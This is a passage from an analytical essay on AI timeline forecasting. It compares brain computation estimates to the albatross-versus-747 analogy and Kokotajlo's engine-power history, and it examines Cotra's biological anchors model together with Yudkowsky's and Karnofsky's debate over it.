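|---|---|---|---|
| The brain performs no FLOPs | Serious damage | None | Little |
| Operation counts ignore results | Serious damage | None, given the right software | Serious damage |
| Speed is one resource among several | Serious damage | Holds only with enough memory and bandwidth | Some damage |
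| Brains are sparse and chips are dense | Serious damage | Depends on whether the program copies the brain's connections | Some damage |

The four objections most weaken the claim that a machine does as much computing as a brain, because that claim needs a common unit and all four show that FLOP/s is a poor one. A narrower claim, such as that the machine matches the brain's rate of synaptic events, can still hold.

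The claim that a machine could do the brain's tasks is less affected, since it doesn't depend on the machine resembling the brain. But it becomes harder to apply to an actual computer, because a chip that is fast enough by Carlsmith's estimate may still be unable to run a program with a weight for every synapse.

The example of a network with random weights weakens the claim that general AI is near more than any other, because it shows that a machine can have any amount of speed and no ability. People who make the claim need evidence that machines have gained abilities as they gained FLOP/s, which only the record of past machines and forecasts can provide. If abilities did rise with FLOP/s, the unit could still be useful for forecasting, even though it describes thinking badly.

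## What the albatross and the 747 show

Spelled out, the critics' argument from the albatross and the Boeing 747 is roughly this:

1. An albatross and a 747 both fly.
2. They do it by different means, so some figures that describe an albatross in flight, such as how many times a second it flaps its wings, mean little for a 747.
3. An aircraft therefore doesn't need to match the albatross on such a figure, and matching it wouldn't make the aircraft fly.
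4. The brain's FLOP/s is a figure of the same kind.
5. A machine therefore doesn't need to match the brain's FLOP/s to be a general AI, and matching it wouldn't make the machine one.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. A 747 doesn't flap its wings, and a clockwork toy that flaps as fast as an albatross stays on the ground. The argument depends on step 4, because birds have other properties besides their flapping rate. A bird's muscles produce a certain amount of power for their weight, and an aeroplane can't take off unaided unless its engine is also powerful for its weight. The brain's FLOP/s could be quite useful for judging how close general AI is if it resembles engine power, but it is useless for that if it resembles flapping.

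### The bird and the airliner in figures

Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, used studies of wild birds to estimate how much energy an albatross needs to fly. The birds averaged 12 metres per second over the ground and used 2.35 times as much energy flying as resting. An albatross at rest uses about 1,833 kilojoules a day, so one in flight uses about 50 watts and covers 240 metres per kilojoule. In a companion calculation for the 747-400, Fernandez (2020) used a fuel consumption of 10.77 kilograms per kilometre on a medium-length flight. At 44 megajoules per kilogram of fuel, the plane uses 474 megajoules per kilometre.

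The table adds the albatross's wingspan from Discover's *Albatross Teaches Drones the Art of Marathon Flights* and the 747's wingspan and cruising speed from its published specifications.

| | Wandering albatross | Boeing 747-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 5.9 to 12.7 kg | 184 tonnes empty, up to 397 at take-off |
| Wingspan | Up to 3.4 m | 64 m |
| Speed | 12 m/s on average | About 250 m/s |
| Load | A meal for its chick | Up to 213 tonnes, including fuel |
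| Energy to fly 1 km | 4.2 kJ | 474,000 kJ |
| Energy to move 1 kg of total mass 1 km | 0.33 to 0.71 kJ | 1.2 to 2.6 kJ |

A 747 is about 20 times as fast as an albatross and carries far more, but the albatross flies over 100,000 times as far on the same energy, mostly because it is so much lighter. Per kilogram, the albatross is only about two to eight times as efficient, according to AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*.

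The bottom row counts the plane and its fuel as part of the weight moved. An airline cares about the energy used per kilogram of passengers and cargo. The albatross can't carry passengers, but a 747 with 40 tonnes of passengers and cargo would use about 12 kilojoules per kilometre for each kilogram of that load.

AI Impacts originally concluded that evolution had produced more efficient flyers than engineers had, measured by energy per kilogram-kilometre. It reversed this conclusion in October 2022 because it added the Airbus Zephyr S, a light solar-powered aircraft. The Zephyr's score works out at 0.009 kilojoules per kilogram-kilometre, between 37 and 80 times better than the albatross's. The scores leave out the energy that albatrosses gain from the wind and that the Zephyr gains from sunlight, so they depend on what counts as fuel.

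Animals still fly much farther than aircraft on the same amount of energy. A monarch butterfly flies 100 to 600 kilometres on a kilojoule, and the Zephyr flies about 1.5 kilometres. But the butterfly uses 2.8 to 15 kilojoules to move a kilogram of its own mass one kilometre, which is worse than the 747. Whether birds, insects or aircraft fly "better" therefore depends on the measure, and almost every measure gives a different winner. AI Impacts treats its results as weak evidence about what either evolution or engineers could achieve, partly because none of these animals and machines evolved or was designed solely for energy efficiency.

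The same data include the Wright Flyer, which made the first controlled, powered flight in a heavier-than-air machine in 1903. It used 16 to 45 kilojoules per kilogram-kilometre, at least 23 times as much as an albatross. The Wright brothers didn't have to match a bird's efficiency to fly, and waiting until they could would have delayed their flight for a long time. This supports step 3 of the argument with a more serious measure than flapping.

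### Airliners, pigeons and drones

Some engineers dismiss brain-inspired computing as "gluing feathers to the wings of an airplane", meaning that it copies features that work in nature whether or not they suit a machine. Olin-Ammentorp accepts that aircraft can do things no bird can, such as carrying hundreds of people across the Pacific at 35,000 feet. But for centuries carrier pigeons delivered small parcels, a job no aircraft could do until engineers developed drones.

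He compares today's large AI models to the 747, because both are too expensive for an ordinary person to build. He hopes that ideas from biology will lead to AI that works outside data centres, much as the drone took over a job for which an airliner was unsuitable and too expensive. He wrote in 2025 that the analogy fails in one respect, because no bird can do an airliner's job, whereas people could still do every task that AI could, though more slowly and with less information to hand. Claims like this about AI need rechecking with each new generation of models.

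Because birds and aircraft fill separate niches, aircraft are a problematic precedent for general AI. Nobody has built a general flying machine that can cross an ocean, find its own fuel, land on a cliff ledge and repair a damaged wing. Engineers have instead built machines that beat birds at particular jobs. If a forecaster in the 1890s had predicted a machine that does everything a bird does, the prediction would still not have come true, even though aircraft have since changed the world.

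### The same air for both

Birds and aircraft do have to deal with the same air. A simple model on Life Itself's climate website gives the force needed to keep a 747 moving at a steady height, and the same equation applies to a bird:

F = ½*c*ρ*Av*² + ½(*mg*)² / (ρ*v*²*S*)

Here *c* measures how streamlined the flyer is, ρ is the density of the air, *A* is the flyer's frontal area, *v* its speed, *m* its mass and *g* the strength of gravity. *S* is the cross-section of the column of air that the wings push downwards, roughly the square of the wingspan. The first term is ordinary drag, which rises with speed. The second is the cost of staying up, which falls with speed because faster wings meet more air every second. The force is lowest at the speed where the two terms are equal, and at that speed:

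F / *mg* = √(*cA* / *S*)

The right-hand side depends only on the flyer's shape. If a bird and an airliner had the same proportions, and muscles were as efficient as engines, both would use the same energy to move a kilogram a kilometre. This helps explain why the albatross and the 747 differ by less than a factor of ten on that measure, even though the plane is at least 14,000 times as heavy.

The model also shows why engines matter. Power is force multiplied by speed. Suppose a machine flies at 12 metres per second and the force it needs is a tenth of its weight. Flying each kilogram of the machine then takes 9.8 × 0.1 × 12, or about 12 watts. If the engine makes up a fifth of the total mass and the propeller wastes 30% of the engine's power, the engine has to deliver about 85 watts for every kilogram it weighs. With an engine that delivers half as much power per kilogram, this machine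 can't maintain level flight in still air, however skilful the pilot.

Power-to-weight is therefore very different from flapping. Both describe birds, but the laws of aerodynamics turn power-to-weight into a requirement for aeroplanes as well.

### Engine power and the decade of flight

That requirement might have let someone forecast the aeroplane. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a late-1800s debate about flying machines and a matching debate about AI today. One character, Shorty, believes that engine power and weight are what count, and that somebody will build a flying machine within a few years of engines matching bird muscle in power per kilogram. Another, Longs, replies that nobody knows what counts. Longs argues that birds soar for long distances without flapping and steer without crashing, that nobody understands how, and that evolution took an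 enormous number of generations to produce them.

In the AI version, Shorty's crucial quantities are the size of a neural network and how long it trains. Longs answers that brains learn from much less data, for reasons nobody understands.

Kokotajlo's research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected the power and weight of historical engines, concentrating on those built before 1910. The graph shows engines improving over time, with powered flight arriving at about the point where they catch up with bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that the Wright brothers' insight and experiments helped determine who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented. A crude comparison of engines with bird muscle would have given roughly the right date.

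Kokotajlo lists several gaps in the data. Nanjajjar couldn't find figures for many engines. Most of the steam-engine weights are for whole locomotives, and Kokotajlo guesses that the engine made up about half the weight. The figure for bird muscle comes from one species. These gaps probably don't matter much, because Kokotajlo is looking for a rough date on a long trend, and he says that even a twofold error in the bird figure would leave the graph basically the same.

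He also argues that the rest of the work followed quickly because more power makes the design problem easier. In the equation above, an engine with twice the power for the same weight can overcome twice the drag at the same speed, so a less efficient shape can still fly. A stronger engine increases the number of designs that could work, and so the chance that someone will find one, though it wouldn't have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine fly. Kokotajlo expects more computing power to help AI researchers in the same way, by letting them build larger networks and train them for longer when a smaller one fails.

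His example of a clumsy design that would fly was a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity. Readers pointed out that a low centre of gravity doesn't keep such a craft upright, and he accepted the correction. Plentiful power would get the machine off the ground, but someone would still have to work out how to control it.

Kokotajlo uses the aeroplane mainly to attack the argument that general AI must be far off because the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. He argues that evolution would have made the brain that way even if a simple network ten times its size could do the same work. A brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy, make birth harder and lengthen childhood, leaving children exposed to predators for longer. Evolution also already tests millions of individuals over millions of generations, so finding clever refinements takes almost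 no extra resources. Some of the brain's complexity may exist to make people want to survive and reproduce, and an AI system doesn't need those drives.

He therefore asks critics who point to a feature of the brain to show both that general AI needs it and that engineers won't find a way to supply it soon after they have enough computing power. He suspects that in 1895 someone could have made a plausible case about energy efficiency, which turned out to be unnecessary, and another about flight control, which was necessary but not hard enough to cause a long delay. He gives learning from little data as an example of a feature for which critics might be able to argue both points.

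### Objections to the precedent

Kokotajlo calls the case weak evidence, and the discussion that followed gave several reasons to agree.

A critic complained that the match was off by a factor of ten and that Kokotajlo had found it a century after the event. Another commenter replied that a method accurate to within a factor of ten for general AI would beat any other he knew. Kokotajlo had chosen power-to-weight before he looked up the numbers, which makes the match somewhat more credible. But he already knew when the aeroplane had arrived and could draw on a century of aerodynamics. Someone in 1890 would have had to pick the right measure without that knowledge, from a list that might have included wing area, flapping and feather structure.

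Gliders were improving as well as engines, and other people had built working ones by the time the Wright brothers began. But nobody had a good way to steer and balance a powered machine. The brothers found one by studying how birds twist their wings, and they used a wind tunnel to test wing shapes. If good engines had arrived in 1850, before there were good gliders, the aeroplane might have followed decades later. A single case can't separate the effect of engine power from the effect of better gliders.

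The choice of what to forecast matters too. *brains planes blimps and algorithms* uses the Wrights' study of birds to argue that aeroplanes have more in common with birds than with blimps, and that AI is closer to a brain than to an ordinary algorithm. But blimps and balloons also fly. The Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloon carried people in 1783 without an engine, even though its inventors wrongly thought that smoke held it up. A forecaster who expected people to fly when engines matched bird muscle would have been 120 years late. There could also be a route to general AI that doesn't depend on matching the brain's hardware.

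One reader offered nuclear fusion as a case with the opposite outcome. Stars are the example from nature. An optimist could have named temperature and pressure as the crucial quantities and assumed that control of the hot gas would soon follow. For decades, experimental reactors have produced temperatures well above that of the sun's centre, but they have not led to a commercial power station. High temperature is necessary for fusion, as engine power is for aeroplanes, but the remaining problems turned out to be much harder.

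Another reader noted that insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved flight separately, while human-level intelligence has evolved only once. There may therefore be fewer ways to think than to fly, in which case having enough computing power would be weaker evidence that general AI is close than having enough engine power was for powered flight. The inference is loose, because human-level intelligence may be rare only because most animals would gain too little from a brain that uses so much energy.

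These objections don't refute the physical part of Kokotajlo's case, since powered aeroplanes did need better engines. The objections are stronger against the idea that the rest normally follows within a few years, which happened with aeroplanes but not with fusion. Kokotajlo wanted someone to study more inventions that have a counterpart in nature, to find out whether flight was typical.

### General AI at 20 watts

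In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that forecasters should give up such comparisons. His essay consists mostly of imagined conversations with people who use facts about biology to calculate when AI will arrive. His main objection is that brains and machines use resources so differently that the amount a brain uses is no guide to how much an AI system will need.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with energy. If comparing resources were a sound method, general AI should arrive when technology can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. Nobody would accept that, because people know how differently neurons and chips use energy. He argues that comparing computation seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains use it and nothing about how the first general AI will. He expects that if they learned the details, they would find the differences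 just as large. He writes that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock", meaning that people can't forecast general AI by comparing two unknowns.

In his alternative picture, the hardware available to researchers grows over time, while the hardware they would need shrinks as they learn more about how to build a mind. General AI becomes possible when the two meet. The brain provides one figure for the hardware evolution needed, using methods quite unlike an engineer's, but that figure doesn't show how much people would need at any given level of knowledge.

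In the essay, an imaginary Hans Moravec gives the natural reply that evolution has no foresight, so once engineers have as much computing power as evolution needed for a human brain, they should be able to work out how to use it. Yudkowsky answers that supercomputers should then have been doing better at matching the vision and agility of spiders, whose brains are tiny. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that enough hardware leads directly to ability, but it is less effective against someone who expects a delay while people work on the software.

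An albatross flies on about 50 watts. By the parody's reasoning, aeroplanes should have arrived when engines reached 50 watts, and steam engines passed that level early in the eighteenth century. Matching the power per kilogram of the same kind of muscle, however, gives a fairly good date. So Yudkowsky is right that matching an animal's use of a resource isn't a valid method in general. Power-to-weight works because of the physics of flight, and someone who had studied only the bird would have had no reason to prefer it to total power.

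However, the objection that organisms and machines use a resource differently would also rule out bird muscle as a guide to engines. A muscle burns sugar and fat at body temperature and pulls on a wing, while a petrol engine explodes fuel in a cylinder and turns a propeller. Bird muscle was still some guide because muscles and engines both deliver mechanical power, and a given weight and shape needs a certain amount of power to stay up, whatever supplies it.

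Yudkowsky's objection is stronger for computing, because no law like the equation for flight fixes how much arithmetic a thought requires.

### Whether FLOP/s is more like flapping or engine power

Engineers can build an aircraft that doesn't flap, but nobody knows how to build an AI system that doesn't compute. Even a device that does no floating-point arithmetic, such as the neural network built into glass, has to turn inputs into suitable outputs by some process. In this respect FLOP/s resembles engine power, and step 4 of the critics' argument is too strong.

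The resemblance would be closer if someone could prove how much computation each task needs, but such proofs exist for only a few tasks. For example, a program that sorts a million items by comparing them two at a time needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Nobody has a similar result for diagnosing an illness or writing a good history book, so for such tasks an estimate of the brain's computation can't serve as a minimum in the way that engine power did for the Wrights.

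A reliable trend could partly take the place of a proof. If engineers find that more powerful aircraft regularly do better, they can use engine power as a guide before anyone explains why. In 2021, Kokotajlo thought there was already plenty of evidence that larger neural networks work better. If more computing keeps improving ability across many kinds of task, it makes up for crude design, as spare engine power does in an aircraft. But such a trend is a fact about AI systems. It could hold even if nobody had ever estimated the brain's FLOP/s, and it doesn't mean that general AI will arrive just when a machine matches the brain's computing power.

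A forecaster who gives that point special meaning needs some reason to think that engineers and evolution get similar results from similar resources. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander reviewed Yudkowsky's dispute with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He found her approach of some use if natural and engineered designs are usually within a few orders of magnitude of each other in efficiency.

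The flight figures support his view on one measure and contradict it on another. In energy used per kilogram-kilometre, every machine AI Impacts lists, including the Wright Flyer, is within a factor of about 140 of the albatross. But a butterfly flies over ten million times as far on a kilojoule as a 747 does. Even on the first measure, the Zephyr is more than 1,000 times as efficient as a paramotor (a paraglider with a propeller strapped to the pilot's back), so a forecaster's estimate of "what engineers can do" depends heavily on which machine they pick.

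In a December 2025 discussion called *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter broadly sympathetic to such forecasts described what it would take to trust them more. Someone would have to fix in advance which measures count and explain why, for instance, we should compare the sizes of a brain and a neural network rather than the computation used to train each. The commenter also wanted more cases, more careful estimates, and a check on whether the gap between nature and engineering was similar across fields in 1950 or 2000.

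The last item on the list was at least a rough theory of why the gap should be similar. The commenter suggested that evolution and human engineering are both searches through possible designs, and that both are still far from the best ones. If so, the quality of their designs might depend mainly on how much searching each has done, and not on whether the object is a wing or a brain. That could apply only to qualities that both searches select for. Evolution and aircraft makers both favour designs that save energy, but there was no selection pressure to minimise FLOPs as such. Evolution had to limit the brain's energy use, size and time to mature, and a design that does well on those could use a lot of computation or a little.

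The commenter still preferred forecasts based on biology to other available methods, while admitting that the support for a constant gap was small and fragile. Aeroplanes don't strengthen that support. They show that a rough comparison with an animal can sometimes give a useful date, but fusion shows that rough comparisons can also fail by many decades. Judging whether general AI will be more like flight or fusion requires looking at what happened to AI systems as their computing grew, and at how much computing went into making them as well as running them.

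## Getting from a brain estimate to a date for general AI

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil turned their brain estimates into dates with the same short calculation. They took the computing speed that a given sum of money would buy, assumed it would keep doubling at a steady rate, and found the year in which it would reach their figure for the brain. If a computer does *C* operations per second, a brain does *B*, and speed doubles every *T* years, the wait is:

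years = *T* × log₂(*B* / *C*)

If a cheap computer in 1998 did 10^9 instructions per second, Moravec's brain estimate of 10^14 was 100,000 times higher. If speeds doubled every 18 months, closing that gap would take 16.6 doublings, or about 25 years. This fits Moravec's expectation that cheap enough machines would arrive in the 2020s.

Because the date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, even large errors in the estimate shift it by relatively little. An estimate ten times too low makes the date five years too early, and one a thousand times too low makes it 15 years too early. The choice of budget matters just as much. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 calculations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to match it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that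 $1,000 would buy 2×10^16 calculations per second, his own estimate for the brain, in 2023.

Those dates are for hardware, and a date for general AI also has to allow time to write the software. Moravec expected the software to be ready at about the same time as the hardware. Kurzweil allowed a few more years, expecting researchers to learn the brain's methods by studying it in detail. He predicted that a machine would pass for a person in conversation by 2029.

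### The software objection

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, complained in a 2000 essay that programs were becoming slower and more bloated as processors became faster. Better chips hadn't made people better at writing software, so he saw no reason to predict the arrival of thinking machines from chip speeds. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, argued in a 2019 book that a bad algorithm on a faster computer just gives the wrong answer sooner. He thought nobody would know how to make a truly intelligent machine even with a computer the size of the universe.

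Route planning shows that faster hardware alone can achieve little. A program that tries every order of visiting 20 places has to check about 2.4×10^18 routes. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only 22 places in about the same time. A better algorithm can plan good routes through thousands of places on an ordinary laptop.

Moravec had already argued in 1998 that computing power sets the pace of AI research. By his account, the power available to a single AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Computers became much cheaper, but laboratories used the savings to give more researchers their own machines. After 1990, the power available to each program rose several hundredfold in eight years, and programs that read text, recognised speech and steered cars began to work well. Russell partly agreed, since he thought faster machines helped mainly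 by letting researchers finish their experiments sooner.

Moravec's history is a reason to think that AI stalls without better hardware. But it gives no way to work out how many years pass between having the hardware and having the program, and without that number the calculation can't give a date for general AI.

### How training changed the argument

With machine learning, forecasters can try to calculate part of that delay, because training uses computing to produce software. This reduces the software problem but doesn't eliminate it, since engineers still need a design that can learn the task and enough examples to train it on.

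Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a machine would be fast enough to run a mind. If training produces the mind, the larger requirement is the total computation used in training. A computer that matched a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 300 million years to perform 10^31 FLOP, which is a fairly low estimate of training compute by the standards of the model described below.

### A childhood as a training run

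The simplest way to estimate training compute from biology is to treat growing up as training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumes that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. With a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

A hundred Rubin chips running at full 16-bit speed would do a human lifetime of computation in 29 days. This much computation was already affordable in 2020. By then, DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP, costing roughly $1 million, to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*. At the same price per FLOP, a human lifetime of computation would have cost $10 million.

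Cotra took that as evidence against the estimate. Several companies could have paid $10 million, or even $1 billion, for a system that would transform the economy, and none had produced one. She also pointed out that AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about things like faces and the edges of objects, which a network has to learn or its designers have to build in.

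She therefore multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000, a factor she admitted was somewhat arbitrary, to get a median of 10^27 FLOP. She then ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 and reduced the probability of anything between 10^23 and 10^27, because she thought companies would probably have succeeded already if so little computation were enough. This raised the median to 10^28. The figure in her forecast was therefore 10,000 times higher than the 10^24 that people often quote as the lifetime estimate.

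### Cotra's six anchors

Ajeya Cotra trusted the lifetime calculation least of the six in her model. She built the model at Open Philanthropy to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This differs slightly from general AI, because a system might transform the economy without matching people at everything. Her model is now mainly of historical interest. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called it the landmark forecast of the early 2020s but no longer found its main date, around the 2050s, plausible.

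The model first estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra treats the brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence. But it isn't obvious what counts as the brain's "training", which could be one childhood or the whole of evolution. She therefore based her estimate on six quantities from biology, called biological anchors, and gave each a probability of being the best guide to the training compute that AI will need.

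| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute, FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network slightly larger than a brain, learning from examples about 32 seconds long | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
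| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with examples about 9 hours long | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with examples about a year long | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | Not estimated | 10% |

The three neural network anchors have 65% of the probability between them. Cotra assumed that an artificial system would be somewhat less efficient than a brain, and would use 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her brain estimate. If its design resembled those of 2020, it would have about 3×10^14 parameters. Its training compute is then:

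training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the FLOP used per second of experience, *H* is the horizon in seconds, and *N* is the number of examples needed. In the AI systems she studied, *N* rose roughly in proportion to the network's number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. Her short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP corresponds to about 3×10^13 examples of 32 seconds each.

The horizon is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. It is very short for a program that predicts the next word in a text, but could be months for one learning to run a company, because the results of a decision can take that long to appear. Lengthening the horizon from half a minute to a year multiplies the computation by about a million, which accounts for most of the gap between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians.

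Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Some researchers told her that a system that could predict what comes next well would have little left to learn, because it would have picked up concepts useful for everything else. If so, horizons could be short. But a system might also need to learn new skills over months, as people do, and each round of evolution's selection for that ability took a whole lifetime.

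One of her side calculations assumes that a share *q* of the training goes to skills that play out over about a second, the same share of what is left goes to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon depends heavily on *q*, which nobody had measured. It is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if *q* is 0.2.

### The genome and evolution

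The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far too few to list the strength of every synapse. Evolution therefore searched among compact instructions for growing brains, and the genome anchor is the assumption that engineers could do something similar with a network of about 750 million parameters. Cotra doubted that they could do so soon. One reason for doubt is that a mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's. She also estimated that, if the anchor were right, training a system that learns new video games as quickly as a person does would have cost only about $2.25 million in 2020, but researchers had tried to make such systems and failed.

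For the evolution anchor, she estimated how much computation all animal brains had done since neurons first appeared, about 600 million years or 10^16 seconds ago. Most of the animals were tiny, so she took the nematode worm as typical:

- 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each = 10^25 FLOP/s
- 10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

She thought engineers could do better, for example by using smaller populations and clearer tests of success than survival in the wild. She still left the median at 10^41, partly because her sum might have missed something, such as the computation needed to imitate what went on inside the cells of very simple animals.

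She argued from existing programs that 10^41 would probably be enough. Training AlphaStar used less computation than her formula assigns to one second of evolution. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish.

*A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the sum includes only the computation done by brains. Animals evolved in a world of weather, food and predators, and someone repeating the process on a computer would have to simulate enough of that world too, which could take much more computation than simulating the brains. The objection is sound if engineers have to rerun evolution, and it makes 10^41 a poor choice for an absolute maximum. It matters less to the forecast, because Cotra gave this anchor a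 weight of only 10% and her estimate covers the computation needed "even given access to" the necessary data and environments.

### From training compute to a year

The second half of the model estimates when somebody could afford the training. The date depends on three trends: how much developers will spend, how much computation a dollar buys, and how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

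She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's gross domestic product. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years.

Algorithmic progress was harder to judge. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with computation halving every two to three and a half years depending on the anchor, because many researchers had worked directly on that image test, which they could not do with transformative AI. She also limited the total improvement to a factor of between 100 and 100,000.

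Here is how the trends combine for the short-horizon anchor, whose requirement halves every three years:

| | 2025 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training budget | $1 billion | $32 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4×10^17 | 6.4×10^18 |
| Training compute someone can afford | 4×10^26 | 2×10^29 |
| Training compute needed | 3×10^30 | 3×10^29 |

In 2025, the requirement is about 8,000 times what anyone can afford. By 2035, it is less than twice what anyone can afford, and it becomes affordable within another year. Anchors with higher requirements take longer, and some may still be unaffordable in 2100.

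Combining all the anchors gave about an 8% chance that the training would be affordable by 2030 and 46% by 2050. She assumed that if all the anchors were too low, transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century.

This method is a large improvement on Moravec's. It includes the computation needed for training, allows for better algorithms, and gives a range of probabilities rather than a single date. But every estimate in it still depends on the assumption that the amount of computation biology used is a useful guide to how much engineers will need.

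### A date, an upper bound or nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed that assumption in his 2021 essay, the source of the parody about a 20-watt AI. He argued that if general AI arrived in 2040, its makers would have used a method nobody knew in 2020, and the model's figures for parameters and examples might not apply to it. If AI arrived in 2025, the method might be familiar, but the model would have been wrong about how much computation it took. He concluded that the anchors would not have helped to predict the date in either case.

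Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy and relied heavily on Cotra's work, defended the model in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the criticisms he had heard. He argued that the model describes one very expensive way to build transformative AI, and that by the time anyone can afford it, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper one. A new method that bypasses the anchors would make AI arrive sooner, which is consistent with treating the model's date as an upper bound.

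Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. A method that needs a lot of computing gives an upper bound only if it would produce general AI, and he suspected that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to brain size and trained in the same way, would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design would probably work, especially if people had decades to improve it. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, but their makers also changed how they train them, so this progress isn't an exact test of Yudkowsky's claim.

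Karnofsky's argument is logically stronger, because a bound doesn't need to describe the method that people eventually use. But the bound is only as reliable as the claim that the compute-heavy method would work, and that method needs more than computation. Someone might have enough chips in 2045 but lack suitable training data, or a government might forbid the project.

Cotra acknowledged such obstacles. She expected her model to be too optimistic about the next few years, because companies might lack the data or be unable to test their systems properly, and too pessimistic about the distant future, because people would probably have found a different route by then. She thought these effects roughly cancelled out, and treated the result as a central estimate. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, ten years later than the model's, because he thought extraordinary predictions called for extra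 caution. This is odd, because he also called 2050 a likely upper bound.

If the model gives an upper bound, it can support the claim that transformative AI will probably arrive by a certain year, but not the claim that it is at least 30 years away. To support the second claim, a forecaster has to show that no method that needs less computation will work. Cotra came closest to this when she argued that companies would already have succeeded if a little more computation than AlphaStar used were enough. Her argument covers only amounts of computation that companies could have afforded by 2020.

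Yudkowsky also objected that Cotra's 2020 report, which gave a date of about 2050, fit a half-joking rule attributed to the writer Charles Platt. The rule is that forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't fit the rule closely, and that some people who used the same model expected transformative AI within 15 years. This weakens the charge that the method always produces the same answer, but it also suggests that the answer depends heavily on who chooses the inputs.

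### The inputs that decide the answer

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made a related criticism, that the forecast rests on one or two inputs despite its detail. On this view, the date depends mostly on something other than the hundreds of pages about brains, genomes and worms.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* provides a partial test. The XPT was a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants included people with unusually good records at predicting events. Some of its questions matched inputs to Cotra's model. Putting the participants' median answers into the model moved its median date from about 2050 to about 2090, and cut the chance of affordable training by 2050 from 46% to 20%. The anchors stayed the same, and most of the change came from two other inputs, the rate at which computation gets cheaper and the growth in spending.

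Daniel Kokotajlo, who tried to test this kind of reasoning by studying early aircraft engines, instead changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought most likely and got a median of around 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that he had started with an intuition and then looked for numbers to fit it. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuition. He agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions, but still found the model useful for setting out and sometimes correcting his beliefs.

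Nostalgebraist's criticism fairly describes where the date comes from, but the list should also include the horizon, which can change the training requirement by a factor of a million. The brain estimate matters less than the model's name suggests. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Cotra thought, the network has to be ten times as large and needs about six times as many examples, so training takes about 60 times as much computation. In the short-horizon example, with spending, prices and algorithms all changing at her rates, that delays the date by about five years. Once spending has reached its limit and algorithms can't improve further, the same error delays it by more than 13 years.

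Algorithmic progress can have a larger effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If progress had continued at that rate since 2020, with no limit on the total improvement, the short-horizon training run would become affordable in about 2027 instead of 2035 or 2036. The paper itself forecasts the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a person would need for them. Part of its evidence is that in two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, multiplying the training compute by a given factor multiplied the task length by a roughly constant factor. The forecast can therefore start from the performance of existing AI systems and needs no estimate of the brain's computing power.

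## How hardware-based forecasts have turned out

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra each forecast when a certain amount of computing would become affordable and what machines would be able to do. Either forecast can be right even if the other is wrong. As of December 2026, most of their hardware dates have passed, but most of their capability dates have not.

### Moravec's cheap machines

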